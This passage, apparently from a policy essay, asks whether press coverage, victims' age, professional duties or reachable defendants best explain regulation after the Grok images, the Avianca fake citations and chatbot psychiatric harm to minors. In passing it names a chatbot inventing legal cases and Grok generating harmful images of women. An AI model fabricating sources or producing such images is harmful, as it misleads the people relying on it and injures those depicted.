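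The victims' age explains some of the differences better than coverage does. Only 21 of the 71 articles on psychiatric harm that Chung and colleagues reviewed were about minors, yet the strictest American rules protect minors. If legislators had followed the news, adults would have received more protection. Legislators probably find it easier to restrict a product for children because few people expect children to look after themselves. But age cannot explain everything, since most of the people in the Grok images appeared to be adult women, and Ofcom kept the part of its investigation that protects adults as well as children.

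Existing professional duties explain the citations case almost completely. Courts already had a rule and could punish the person who had signed the document. A teenager who confides in a chatbot has no professional duty to check what it says. By the same reasoning, officials would probably hold a doctor personally responsible for copying a wrong dose from a chatbot, but not a patient who did the same, however the press covered the two events.

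There was an identifiable company every time, so having one matters less than whether the law could easily reach someone else. OpenAI was known to have built the chatbot that invented the cases cited in the Avianca lawsuit, but judges could fine the lawyers in front of them. To deal with the Grok images one user at a time, Ofcom would have had to find thousands of anonymous people. X, which ran both the chatbot and the site where the images spread, was much easier to reach.

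The press still seems to have mattered where it revealed something officials could not have seen for themselves, as with Meta's rules. It may also have affected how quickly officials acted. Three cases are too few to separate these influences, especially because the cases differ in several ways at once.

These cases also attracted heavy coverage, so they cannot show what happens to problems that the press ignores. Regulators may deal with some of those quietly, and others may continue for years because nobody outside the affected families has heard of them. A researcher could spend several years tracking complaints to a consumer protection agency, including the many that never became news. If complaints without coverage led to new duties for companies about as often as equally serious ones with coverage, the press would deserve little credit for those duties.
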